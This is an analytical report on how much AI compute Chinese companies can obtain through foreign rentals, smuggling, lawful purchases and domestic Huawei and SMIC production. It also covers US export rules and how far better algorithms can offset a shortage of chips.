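Until November 2026, arrangements like this were largely lawful. The controls applied to shipments of chips, and a Chinese company could use a chip in Malaysia over the internet without anyone shipping it to China. Providers still could not serve customers on sanctions lists or allow certain uses. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS now makes broader claims about which past arrangements were illegal, but the firm considers those claims open to dispute.

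The best available estimate of the channel's size is ChinaTalk's, at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It adds up known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and then multiplies the result to allow for projects nobody has discovered. This makes renting the largest of the four sources in its count of the compute available to Chinese companies:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Range |
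|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Lawful purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

Smuggling accounts for 16 per cent of this total, about half the one-third share in Epoch AI's estimate. The shares differ partly because Epoch AI leaves out rented chips. Adding ChinaTalk's rental figure to Epoch AI's total lowers the smuggled share to less than a quarter.

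Some of the rentals are very large. The House committee reports that ByteDance was using Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, equivalent to about 90,000 H100s. Before the deal, Aolani reportedly owned only about $100 million of hardware. ByteDance also gained access to more than 2,000 B200s in Norway through a Singapore subsidiary. This subsidiary supplied 73 per cent of its British landlord's revenue in 2025 (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*).

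Distance probably doesn't stop Chinese developers from using rented chips abroad for large training runs, although ChinaTalk suggests that the delay in sending data probably does. The chips in a training run exchange most of their data with each other, inside the data centre, and the developer only has to send the training data and instructions from China. Alibaba was reportedly training its Qwen models in Southeast Asia. Chinese rules about sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than distance.

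### What the November 2026 rule changes

The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, applies to exports and transfers of chips rather than to the rental contract. According to Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of compute to Chinese-headquartered companies. The threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or about 300 B200s. ByteDance's Norwegian rental is more than six times that size, and its Malaysian rental is well over a hundred times that size.

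Data centres that share work over a network are counted together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting connected chips between buildings. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Operators that were already above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or risk losing access to future chips.

To curb smuggling, the US now requires exporters to get licences for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter files reports. Stan (2026) adds in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that Washington may restrict trade with countries that tolerate evasion.

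It is too early to know how much the rule will reduce rentals. BIS can approve licences, and smaller rentals don't need one. The rule also exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. ByteDance has a very large recommendation business, and officials may find it hard to tell from outside whether a group of chips is ranking videos or training a language model.

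Supply was already tightening before the rule came out. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* on 9 November that Nvidia was requiring overseas partners to reserve a 51 per cent share for non-Chinese customers. The same article put the black-market price of a B300 rack at $2.8 million. As with smuggled memory, the high price suggests that smugglers were not meeting demand.

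### Lawful sales and Beijing's refusals

ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, estimates that Chinese buyers bought 1,495,000 H20s before the United States restricted the chip in April 2025. They paid almost $18 billion. These chips equal about 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, which is why lawful purchases look small in the table, but about 1.8 million in memory speed. For work limited by memory speed, the H20s that Washington allowed were probably more useful to China than all the smuggled chips.

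After Washington allowed H20 sales again, Beijing discouraged purchases of the chip, and it also held up the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way to licensed H200 sales in January. The House committee cites reports from that month that Beijing had approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance that could have totaled more than 400,000 chips. But Nvidia had sold none by mid-May.

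Washington kept approving new buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including the telecoms company ZTE in July. *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200* (Ferreira, 2026) notes that Beijing still had the final decision. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the number as limited. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that this meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

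No public source gives the total delivered since then. The American rule capped shipments to China at half the number sold for use in the United States, among other limits. But Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers by May, and if each could buy 100,000 chips, the licences would have covered up to a million H200s. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. So from the summer of 2025, Beijing did more than Washington to keep lawful Nvidia chips out of China, and American controls were not the only cause of China's chip shortage in 2026.

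### A forecast with the channels mixed up

Erich Grunewald, who worked on the CNAS estimate, forecast how much compute China would acquire in 2026, not counting rented chips. The median forecast was equivalent to 320,000 Nvidia B300s, with a 90 per cent range of 150,000 to 600,000. Grunewald expected licensed H200s to supply about 60 per cent of that compute and Huawei's Chinese-made chips about 25 per cent. The rest would come from smuggled chips and from Huawei chips made abroad through front companies.

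A B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, or 3.8 times if its 4-bit speed is counted. The table uses both ratios.

| Source | Forecast for 2026, in H100-equivalents | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 480,000 to 730,000 | None by mid-May, then a limited number from August |
| Huawei chips made in China | 200,000 to 300,000 | About 880,000, on Epoch AI's estimate |
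| Smuggled chips and Huawei chips made abroad | 120,000 to 180,000 | No estimate yet |
| Total | 800,000 to 1.2 million | Probably within the forecast's range |

The H200 forecast was almost certainly much too high. Even if ByteDance and Tencent had received every chip their licences allowed, they would have had only 200,000. Grunewald's forecast for Huawei was too low by a factor of about three or four, partly because it assumed, as SemiAnalysis did, that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would limit production. The two errors largely cancel, so the total may turn out fairly accurate even though most of the compute came from a different source than forecast.

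The Chinese government, as well as Washington, decides which chips Chinese companies can buy, and in 2026 it was willing to accept a shortage to help its own chipmakers. Other forecasts may repeat the H200 error if they assume that Chinese companies, being short of chips, will buy any good chip Washington allows.

### The enforcers' reply

Supporters of the controls blame much of the smuggling on weak enforcement. CNAS estimated that smugglers in three reported cases made about $140 million in profit, while BIS had $55 million a year to enforce export controls. CNAS wanted Congress to raise BIS's total budget from $191 million to $313 million and to reward whistleblowers with a share of the fines. The House committee argues that low limits on civil penalties give exporters little reason to check their customers carefully, and wants Congress to raise those limits.

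CNAS also proposes location checks. In one version, a trusted server sends a coded message to the chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem closer. The pending Chip Security Act could make such checks compulsory.

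Nvidia has developed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, and has created new compliance posts. Huang told the Senate that no company could stop smuggling alone. McGuire thinks the Megaspeed affair shows the danger of leaving enforcement to private companies.

These measures could plausibly reduce smuggling considerably, because a few large schemes seem to account for most of it. Epoch AI thinks the recent disruption of several major operations may already have reduced it. But the measures would take time, and the controls have been in place since 2022. The measures also wouldn't cover rented chips, which fall under the new licensing rule, and nobody has yet been able to measure that rule's effect.

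### What would settle the total

Two estimates of China's compute agree closely, but this is weak evidence that either is right. The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the work Chinese AI systems do needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. It then assumes that 20 per cent of China's compute is in use at any moment, which gives a total of 2.8 million. The total would be 5.6 million if the true share were 10 per cent, and 1.9 million if it were 30 per cent.

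Cloud companies' customer records hold the missing information on rented chips. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers how much of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say. BIS did not publish a figure with its new rule either, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). But operators that want to keep large Chinese customers must apply for licences by February 2027, and those applications should give officials a much better count.

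To count smuggled chips, McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and its customers to establish how many chips went to each data centre in Southeast Asia. They could start by picking 1,000 serial numbers at random from the chips Nvidia has sold abroad and looking for each chip. If 3 per cent of all the chips sold abroad were missing, the investigators would fail to find about 30 of the 1,000, and could conclude that the true share was probably between 2 and 4 per cent. The highest figure in that range is twice the lowest, compared with more than five times in Epoch AI's present range. The investigators would still have to find out how many of the missing chips had gone to China.

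## Whether China can make its own AI chips

China already makes hundreds of thousands of AI chips and runs popular services on them, but their combined compute is tiny compared with Nvidia's output. In September 2026 Epoch AI projected that Huawei would produce about 1 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2028 if it used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Even on very optimistic assumptions, Huawei would not come close to matching Nvidia by 2030. Chinese suppliers' share of China's AI chip market has still risen to about half.

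### Printing fine patterns with older machines

Export controls keep extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines out of China, so SMIC prints its most advanced chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The narrowest line a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

0.28 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture,

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines because they hold water between the lens and the wafer, use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35. Their limit is about 40 nanometres. An EUV machine uses 13.5-nanometre light with an aperture of 0.33, and its limit is about 11.

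Multiple patterning gets round the DUV limit. The chipmaker prints every second line of a dense pattern, etches those lines, and then prints the missing ones in the gaps. The second set has to land within a few nanometres of its proper place. Finer patterns need three or four rounds, which take up more machine time and give the factory more chances to spoil the chip. If a process had 30 extra steps and each spoiled 1 per cent of the chips, only 74 per cent would survive. (The figures are invented.)

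SMIC has used this method to reach the 7-nanometre class, a generation name rather than a measurement. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's densest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC's processes to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's until at least 2030.

SMIC has plenty of chipmaking machines. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that ASML's NXT:1980, a DUV machine that can make 7-nanometre chips, could still be sold to China and even to some SMIC sites. Japanese suppliers eagerly sold to China in the months between an American export rule and Japan's matching one, and many earned more than 40 per cent of their revenue there. Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest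 buyer. Unlike a stockpile of memory chips, these machines can keep making chips for years if their owners can get parts and repairs.

China is also starting to build its own immersion machines. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reported in July that production had begun and was moving towards limited commercial use. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reported in November that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) claimed more than 90 per cent of the key components in its wafer-printing machines were Chinese. Domestic production matters because the pending MATCH Act would ban exports of all ASML's immersion machines to China. But the origin of a machine's components does not show how fine a pattern it prints, how accurately it aligns successive exposures,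 or how many wafers it handles in a day.

EUV is much further off. CSIS cites reports that former ASML engineers have built an EUV machine in a secure Shenzhen laboratory, partly from parts of older ASML machines. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* describes a separate 15-watt source as still years from viability. ASML's production machines use light sources of at least 250 watts, so each exposure with a 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long.

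### Why Huawei made its chips smaller

A factory's yield is the share of its chips that work. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the yield is about

e^(−defect density × chip area),

so it falls quickly as chips get larger. Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres, assuming a yield of 70 per cent. At the same defect density, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

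Huawei's Ascend 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. Under Epoch AI's assumption, the smaller dies would raise the yield from about 18 to 35 per cent, doubling the working silicon from each wafer. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank the dies, even though it made the chip slower. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, but SMIC has to make most of the 950's.

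Published figures for SMIC's yields are rough. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) put SMIC's yield below 50 per cent at 7 nanometres, against 90 per cent for TSMC. In *From Chips to LLMs*, Kumar and Sahu give about 20 per cent for SMIC's 5-nanometre process. A yield means little unless the chip's size is known, so these figures can't be compared closely.

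Poor yields make Huawei's chips expensive, but they are not what limits production. A standard wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres. At a yield of 35 per cent, 50 of those dies work, enough for 25 Ascend 950s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million of these chips in 2026, which would take about 3,500 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month by then. Even if the true yield were half as high, Huawei would need only about an eighth of that capacity.

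### Chinese high-bandwidth memory

Memory is the tighter limit. To make HBM, a factory drills thousands of vertical holes through memory dies, fills them with copper and stacks eight or more dies. One bad die or bond can ruin the stack. If each layer had a 95 per cent chance of being good, 66 per cent of eight-layer stacks would work, but only 54 per cent of twelve-layer ones.

American controls on the machines for making HBM have gaps. Epoch AI notes that the rules cover etching machines for the vertical holes from the American company Lam Research, but not those from Japan's Tokyo Electron. Patel and colleagues say that older machines can do the same job as some restricted bonding machines, but more slowly.

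CXMT has made progress in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In August 2026 The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that it was making small quantities of HBM3E, the type that earned most of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. In late October Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that CXMT had sent samples to several chip designers and planned limited production within two months. Its yield was only 20 to 30 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent at South Korea's SK Hynix, so it has to process 2.3 to 3.5 times as much memory as SK Hynix for each good unit. In tests its HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, and one of Reuters' sources expected it to cost more than foreign equivalents.

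Companies don't normally start production at a yield this low, but CXMT is doing so because Chinese chip designers can't get enough memory elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests mass production could follow in 2027.

### Packaging

Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips with the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and again with the 970 in late 2028. The 960 will use the same SMIC process as the 950, and Epoch AI expects the 970's process to be only 20 per cent denser, so most of the improvement has to come from putting more silicon into each package.

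China is fairly strong in packaging, because companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades. But a mistake in a bigger package destroys more good dies and memory. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, find signs that Huawei is already struggling with parts of uneven quality. Huawei sorts both processors and memory by quality and pairs weak memory with weak processors, whereas Nvidia sorts its processors and sells the weaker ones as lesser models.

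Huawei's longer-term answer is LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of logic on another to fit more transistors into the same area. Most of the bonding machines it needs are outside the export controls. But a stack works only if both dies do. At Epoch AI's yield figures, about half of the stacks made from small phone dies would work, but only 1 or 2 per cent of those made from 800-square-millimetre dies. Huawei is starting with phones and does not plan an Ascend AI chip that uses LogicFolding until 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked logic in 2028, made on a much denser process.

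### Software

Nvidia released its programming platform, CUDA, in 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, came out more than ten years later. In 2025 Blablová and Rahman reported complaints of frequent crashes and poor documentation, and Huawei was sending engineers to help customers move their programs over.

Observers disagree about how much of this gap remains. Epoch AI called CANN "years behind CUDA" in September 2026. A month later, Shan and Patel called Huawei's software ecosystem mature and predicted that DeepSeek would run mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. DeepSeek had just released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools. The two companies need each other because Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to test its chips and DeepSeek can't buy enough chips from Nvidia. The 950 should also be easier to program because its hardware supports CUDA's style of programming.

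The best evidence for Shan and Patel's view came on 1 December 2026, when DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports. DeepSeek says the code already handles large-scale user traffic. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) that users of the live service on the 950DT typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first token of an answer and then received about 138 tokens a second. Their prompts averaged 98,440 tokens.

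DeepSeek also reports in the release that each chip takes in 929,600 prompt tokens a second, but 97.2 per cent of those tokens repeat text that the system has already processed and stored, so the chip processes only 26,030 new tokens a second. Even a chip well behind Nvidia's best can be well worth buying. DeepSeek estimates revenue of about 118 yuan per chip per hour at off-peak prices. If a chip stayed that busy, it would earn back a price of 250,000 yuan in about three months, before the cost of electricity, servers and staff.

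The release shows that Ascend chips can serve a modern model quickly to many users. It is weaker evidence about training, which depends more on how well thousands of chips work together. Even large-scale traffic on Ascend chips could be a small share of DeepSeek's total.

### Linking more chips together

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72 chips in one rack. Based on the specifications Blablová and Rahman list, the Huawei system has about 1.8 times the 16-bit arithmetic speed of 72 Nvidia B200s, but it needs 5.3 times as many chips, which together draw about 3.7 times as much power. The optical links between racks use additional power. China has abundant electricity, so the extra power use is less of a problem for Huawei than it would be for most companies.

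Communication between chips is the harder problem. During training, chips repeatedly finish a piece of work and then wait for results from other chips. Kumar and Sahu say chips running a large model can spend up to half their time communicating. A CloudMatrix chip sends data to the others at about 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for a Blackwell chip in Nvidia's rack.

The next system, which Huawei planned to ship in late 2026, connects up to 8,192 chips. No affordable network lets that many chips communicate at full speed at once, so Huawei arranges them in levels: 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a pod. Huawei's advertised speed is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network. Epoch AI points out that data for a distant chip may be delayed on a crowded link, and that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how often this happens.

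Programmers can reduce the problem by keeping most communication between neighbouring chips. The design of many recent models also helps, because they consist of many "experts", only a few of which process each token. If programmers spread the experts over many chips, each chip holds less of the model and mostly exchanges small messages.

More chips also mean more breakdowns. If each chip and its links failed once in five years on average, a Huawei pod of 8,192 chips would have a failure about every five hours. About 1,600 Nvidia B300s would match the pod's total 8-bit speed and have a failure roughly every 27 hours. (The failure rate is invented, but the ratio between the two intervals depends only on the number of chips.) Large training runs are still possible on Huawei's systems, but they will probably get less computing from each chip than the specifications suggest.

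### Epoch AI's projection to 2030

Epoch AI puts Huawei's chips three to four years behind Nvidia's throughout the decade. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close in performance to the B200, which Nvidia released in late 2024. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, nearly the same ratio as in McGuire's forecast. That comparison uses the Ascend 950. The Ascend 960 would halve the ratio if it arrives on time at the end of 2027.

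To project total output, Epoch AI starts with the number of wafers that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, will turn into HBM. It then estimates Huawei's share of that memory, how many chips that share would supply, and how fast the chips will be.

| Scenario | Huawei's output, in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | about 120,000 | 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | just under 1 million | 1% |
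| 2028, adding ten times as much smuggled HBM | 11 million | 11% |
| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 12 to 18% of Nvidia's output in 2028 |

In the smuggling scenario, Huawei would have to buy more than $40 billion of illicit memory in a year, sixteen times the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. Epoch AI calls this implausible and includes it to show that even smuggling on that scale would not close the gap. SMIC might also be unable to make enough chips. The Ascend 960 should be about as fast as an H100 but needs roughly twice as much silicon as a 950. At a 35 per cent yield, making 11 million 960s would take more than 70,000 wafers a month, nearly all the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC in 2027.

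The 2030 scenario assumes that Chinese factories process 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30 per cent of them for HBM. Other high estimates put the monthly total at only 1.4 million. The comparison also overstates Huawei's position, because Nvidia's output will keep growing after 2028. Epoch AI expects that output to quadruple between 2026 and 2028. If it quadrupled again by 2030, Huawei's share would be 3 to 4.5 per cent.

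In the projection, Huawei's compute output using only Chinese HBM grows about eightfold from 2026 to 2028, while Nvidia's grows about fourfold. This cuts Nvidia's lead from nearly 200 times to about 100 times. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte. In 2028, it has 11 times as much HBM and gets 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte. Once Chinese memory becomes more plentiful, controls on chipmaking machines will matter more than controls on HBM.

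### The assumptions that matter most

CXMT's growth is the most important factor on the Chinese side. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI treats these as year-end figures and allows five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip. Together, these two choices cut its 2026 estimate by three quarters.

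"Chinese HBM only" also leaves out chips that Huawei can make with other Chinese memory. In 2026 these include 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, whose memory probably comes from CXMT. Adding them raises Huawei's output with Chinese memory to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 per cent of Nvidia's. The headline figure for 2026 therefore understates what Huawei can make without foreign memory by a factor of four. By 2028 the same number of 950PRs would add less than half a percentage point, because Nvidia's output will be much larger.

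The designs of Nvidia's future chips are uncertain as well. Epoch AI assumes that the Rubin Ultra will carry 256 gigabytes of memory, but early reports gave a terabyte and later ones as little as 192 gigabytes. The less memory each chip needs, the more chips Nvidia can make. Huawei's share also depends on the unit used. Measured by memory speed instead of arithmetic, it is 3.2 per cent in 2028. Memory speed is a better guide to how much text Huawei's chips could generate.

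Including every chip designer in China and the United States would give about the same ratio as comparing Huawei with Nvidia alone. Epoch AI assumes that other Chinese designers will get 35 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2028, so China's total could be about one and a half times Huawei's. Similarly, Nvidia accounts for only about two thirds of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon account for most of the rest.

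All of these corrections are far smaller than a factor of 100. SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 was off by a factor of four, and this projection could easily be off by a factor of two or three, but Huawei would still be far behind.

### How market share can rise while compute stays small

In China's own AI chip market, by contrast, Huawei had a 28 per cent share and Nvidia 34 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Four other Chinese suppliers together had another 19 per cent. By July, the Chinese share had passed 50 per cent, according to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* relays a forecast that it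 will reach 90 per cent.

Huawei's share rose both because it shipped more chips and because Nvidia shipped fewer. Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 a year later, while Nvidia's fell by 44 per cent, from about 1.2 million to 678,000. Huawei's increase made up for only about half of Nvidia's decline.

IDC's figures imply that all suppliers together shipped about 4 million AI chips in China in 2025 and 2 million in the first half of 2026, so the market hardly grew in units. Chinese companies were taking a larger share of that market, while Nvidia's worldwide output was rising by about a third. IDC also counts slow and fast chips equally, and its Nvidia total seems to include many weaker models.

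CSIS finds a similar shift in chipmaking machines. Chinese suppliers had 10 to 15 per cent of their home market before the controls, 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025, which beat an official target of 30 per cent. Their share reached 40 per cent in etching and thin-film deposition. This is good evidence that Chinese factories now buy Chinese machines they would once have rejected. But CSIS thinks the gains probably reflect sales for older kinds of chip. China is weakest in lithography, which is also what limits SMIC most. China also missed its target of making 70 per cent of all its chips at home by 2025, reaching only about 30 per cent.

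### What would settle the dispute

CXMT's output of HBM is the first thing to watch. Epoch AI's projection of Huawei's output depends on CXMT processing about 55,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2027. If CXMT reaches 100,000 by then, Huawei's output could be a year ahead of the projection. If CXMT is still near 30,000, Huawei will have to use smuggled HBM or slower memory.

Yields would show whether China can afford to expand. CXMT's yield of 20 to 30 per cent is tolerable in a shortage with government support, but a yield of 60 per cent would at least double its output from the same machines. For SMIC, the important yield is for large dies made on its 5-nanometre process. Neither company publishes its yields, but falling prices and larger dies in new Ascend chips would be good indirect signs of improvement.

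Training a frontier model wholly on Chinese chips would test whether the chips, networks and software work together at scale. The number of chips is no longer the obstacle. Suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ operations, about 17 times as many as the example at the beginning. An Ascend 950 can do about 5 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second, and a large run might use 30 per cent of that capacity. At that rate, about 86,000 of them could finish the run in three months, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make more than ten times that many in 2026.

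No Chinese developer has clearly trained a frontier model entirely on Chinese chips yet. iFlytek reportedly trained a language model entirely on Chinese hardware in January 2024, but the model was not at the frontier, and by mid-2025 Huawei's published runs had used only several thousand chips (Blablová and Rahman). DeepSeek designed its V4 model to run on Chinese chips, but Kumar and Sahu report that it probably trained the model on a mix of Nvidia H800s and Ascend 910Cs. Even a run that used only 910Cs would not prove that China can do without foreign factories, because many of those chips contain TSMC dies and Korean memory. The clearest test would be a leading model trained on Ascend 950s with memory from CXMT.

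## Whether better algorithms can replace chips

Chinese factories will make far less compute than Nvidia for years, so Chinese developers have a strong incentive to get more out of each chip. Better algorithms can make up for a lot of missing hardware. If algorithms keep improving at recent rates, a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute could match the leader's present model in one to two years. But the leader can use the same algorithms on more chips, and by then will probably have a better model.

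### Effective compute and the length of the delay

Researchers combine hardware and methods in one quantity, effective compute:

E = C × A

C is physical compute, measured in FLOP, and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference year. If algorithms become three times as efficient, a developer can do with 10²⁵ FLOP what used to take 3 × 10²⁵.

Suppose a leader trains a model today with compute C, and a rival can afford only C/r. The rival can match that model once efficiency has improved by a factor of r. If efficiency improves a-fold each year, this takes t years, where aᵗ = r, or

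t = ln r / ln a

A compute advantage of 7 to 1 is slightly more than Rhodium expects the United States to have in 2027 under current policy. That advantage delays the rival by about 1.8 years if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and by about 1.1 years if efficiency grows sixfold each year.

| Leader's advantage in compute | Delay at a = 3 | Delay at a = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 1 | 1.8 years | 1.1 years |
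| 12 to 1 (Rhodium's estimate for 2027 with strict enforcement) | 2.3 years | 1.4 years |
| 100 to 1 (Nvidia against Huawei in 2028, with only Chinese HBM) | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's compute to the rival's. Each doubling of that ratio adds between five and eight months, so even a huge advantage delays the rival by only a few years. The delay stays finite as long as algorithms keep getting more efficient. The rival would hit a ceiling only if efficiency stopped improving at the scale of its own training runs.

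The formula overstates the delay because it holds the rival's compute constant. If the rival's training runs grow by a factor of g each year, the delay is ln r / (ln a + ln g). With McGuire's 4.2-fold growth for both sides, a sevenfold disadvantage delays the rival by only seven to nine months, which is not far from most measured gaps between American and Chinese models.

Two other assumptions make the formula underestimate the delay. The first is that methods spread immediately. If the rival learns each method s years late, the delay grows by s years. The second is that a method saves as much compute in a small training run as in a large one.

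The ratio r should compare the compute each side uses for a single model, not national totals, so China can also reduce r by concentrating its chips, as Heim pointed out.

### How fast efficiency improves

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or 2.83 times as efficient each year (cited in Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) put the rate at about sixfold a year.

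The newer estimate combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. It measures the effect of compute alone using three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation share a training recipe but differ in size. It counts any improvement at the frontier that extra compute cannot explain as the result of better methods.

Sixfold is a rough central figure. One Llama generation implied a fourfold gain per year and another a twentyfold gain, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. At 50, a sevenfold disadvantage would take six months to make up, and at 1 the rival would never catch up. Other estimates don't narrow the range much. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites figures from 3 to 60.

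Ho and colleagues estimate from the same data that a developer whose compute stopped growing would still gain about 0.3 points a year on their scale, while the frontier gains 0.55. It would improve at roughly half the frontier's speed and fall another five or six months behind each year.

Anthropic attributes even more of its own models' progress to algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, credits them with most of the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has clarified that this includes the later stage in which models practise tasks. A commenter there noted that the largest Claude models may still have used more.

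About 32,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ operations in three months, at 40 per cent of their peak speed. That is little more than 1 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute available to Chinese companies. China therefore has enough chips for the final training run of a model this size. Its developers may lack Anthropic's methods, or the compute to discover them. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

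Many of the recent gains came after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. Further practice on tasks can raise capability a good deal, which makes it harder to express A as a single number.

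### Gains that need scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain in experiments on small language models and found very little of it. They removed modern improvements from a model, mostly one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Together, the changes they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Adding published estimates for methods they could not test brought the total to less than a factor of 100.

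They think the rest depends on scale. Their main example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending this trend to 2023 training runs gives a total gain of 3,360-fold from all methods, much closer to 22,000.

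A hundredfold gain from 2012 to 2023 is about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a sevenfold disadvantage would take more than four and a half years to overcome. Small developers therefore gain much less from new algorithms than the usual estimates suggest.

A leading Chinese laboratory is not small in this sense, though. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 250 times as much compute as the 2023 training run in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation. Gundlach and colleagues also extrapolate very far, since their largest test model had 29 million parameters, while V3 uses 37 billion for each token. If frontier training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, a rival with a seventh of the leader's compute works at the scale the leader used 16 months earlier. Most methods that help the leader now should still help at that scale, but somewhat less.

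*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of how the gain from better algorithms can depend on scale. A company triples its training compute in a year and finds that its old methods would have needed about 3.3 times as much compute to match the new model. When it tries the new methods at the old scale, the gain is only 2.5-fold. With the smaller gain, a rival with a seventh of the compute would take 2.1 years to match the company's model instead of 1.6.

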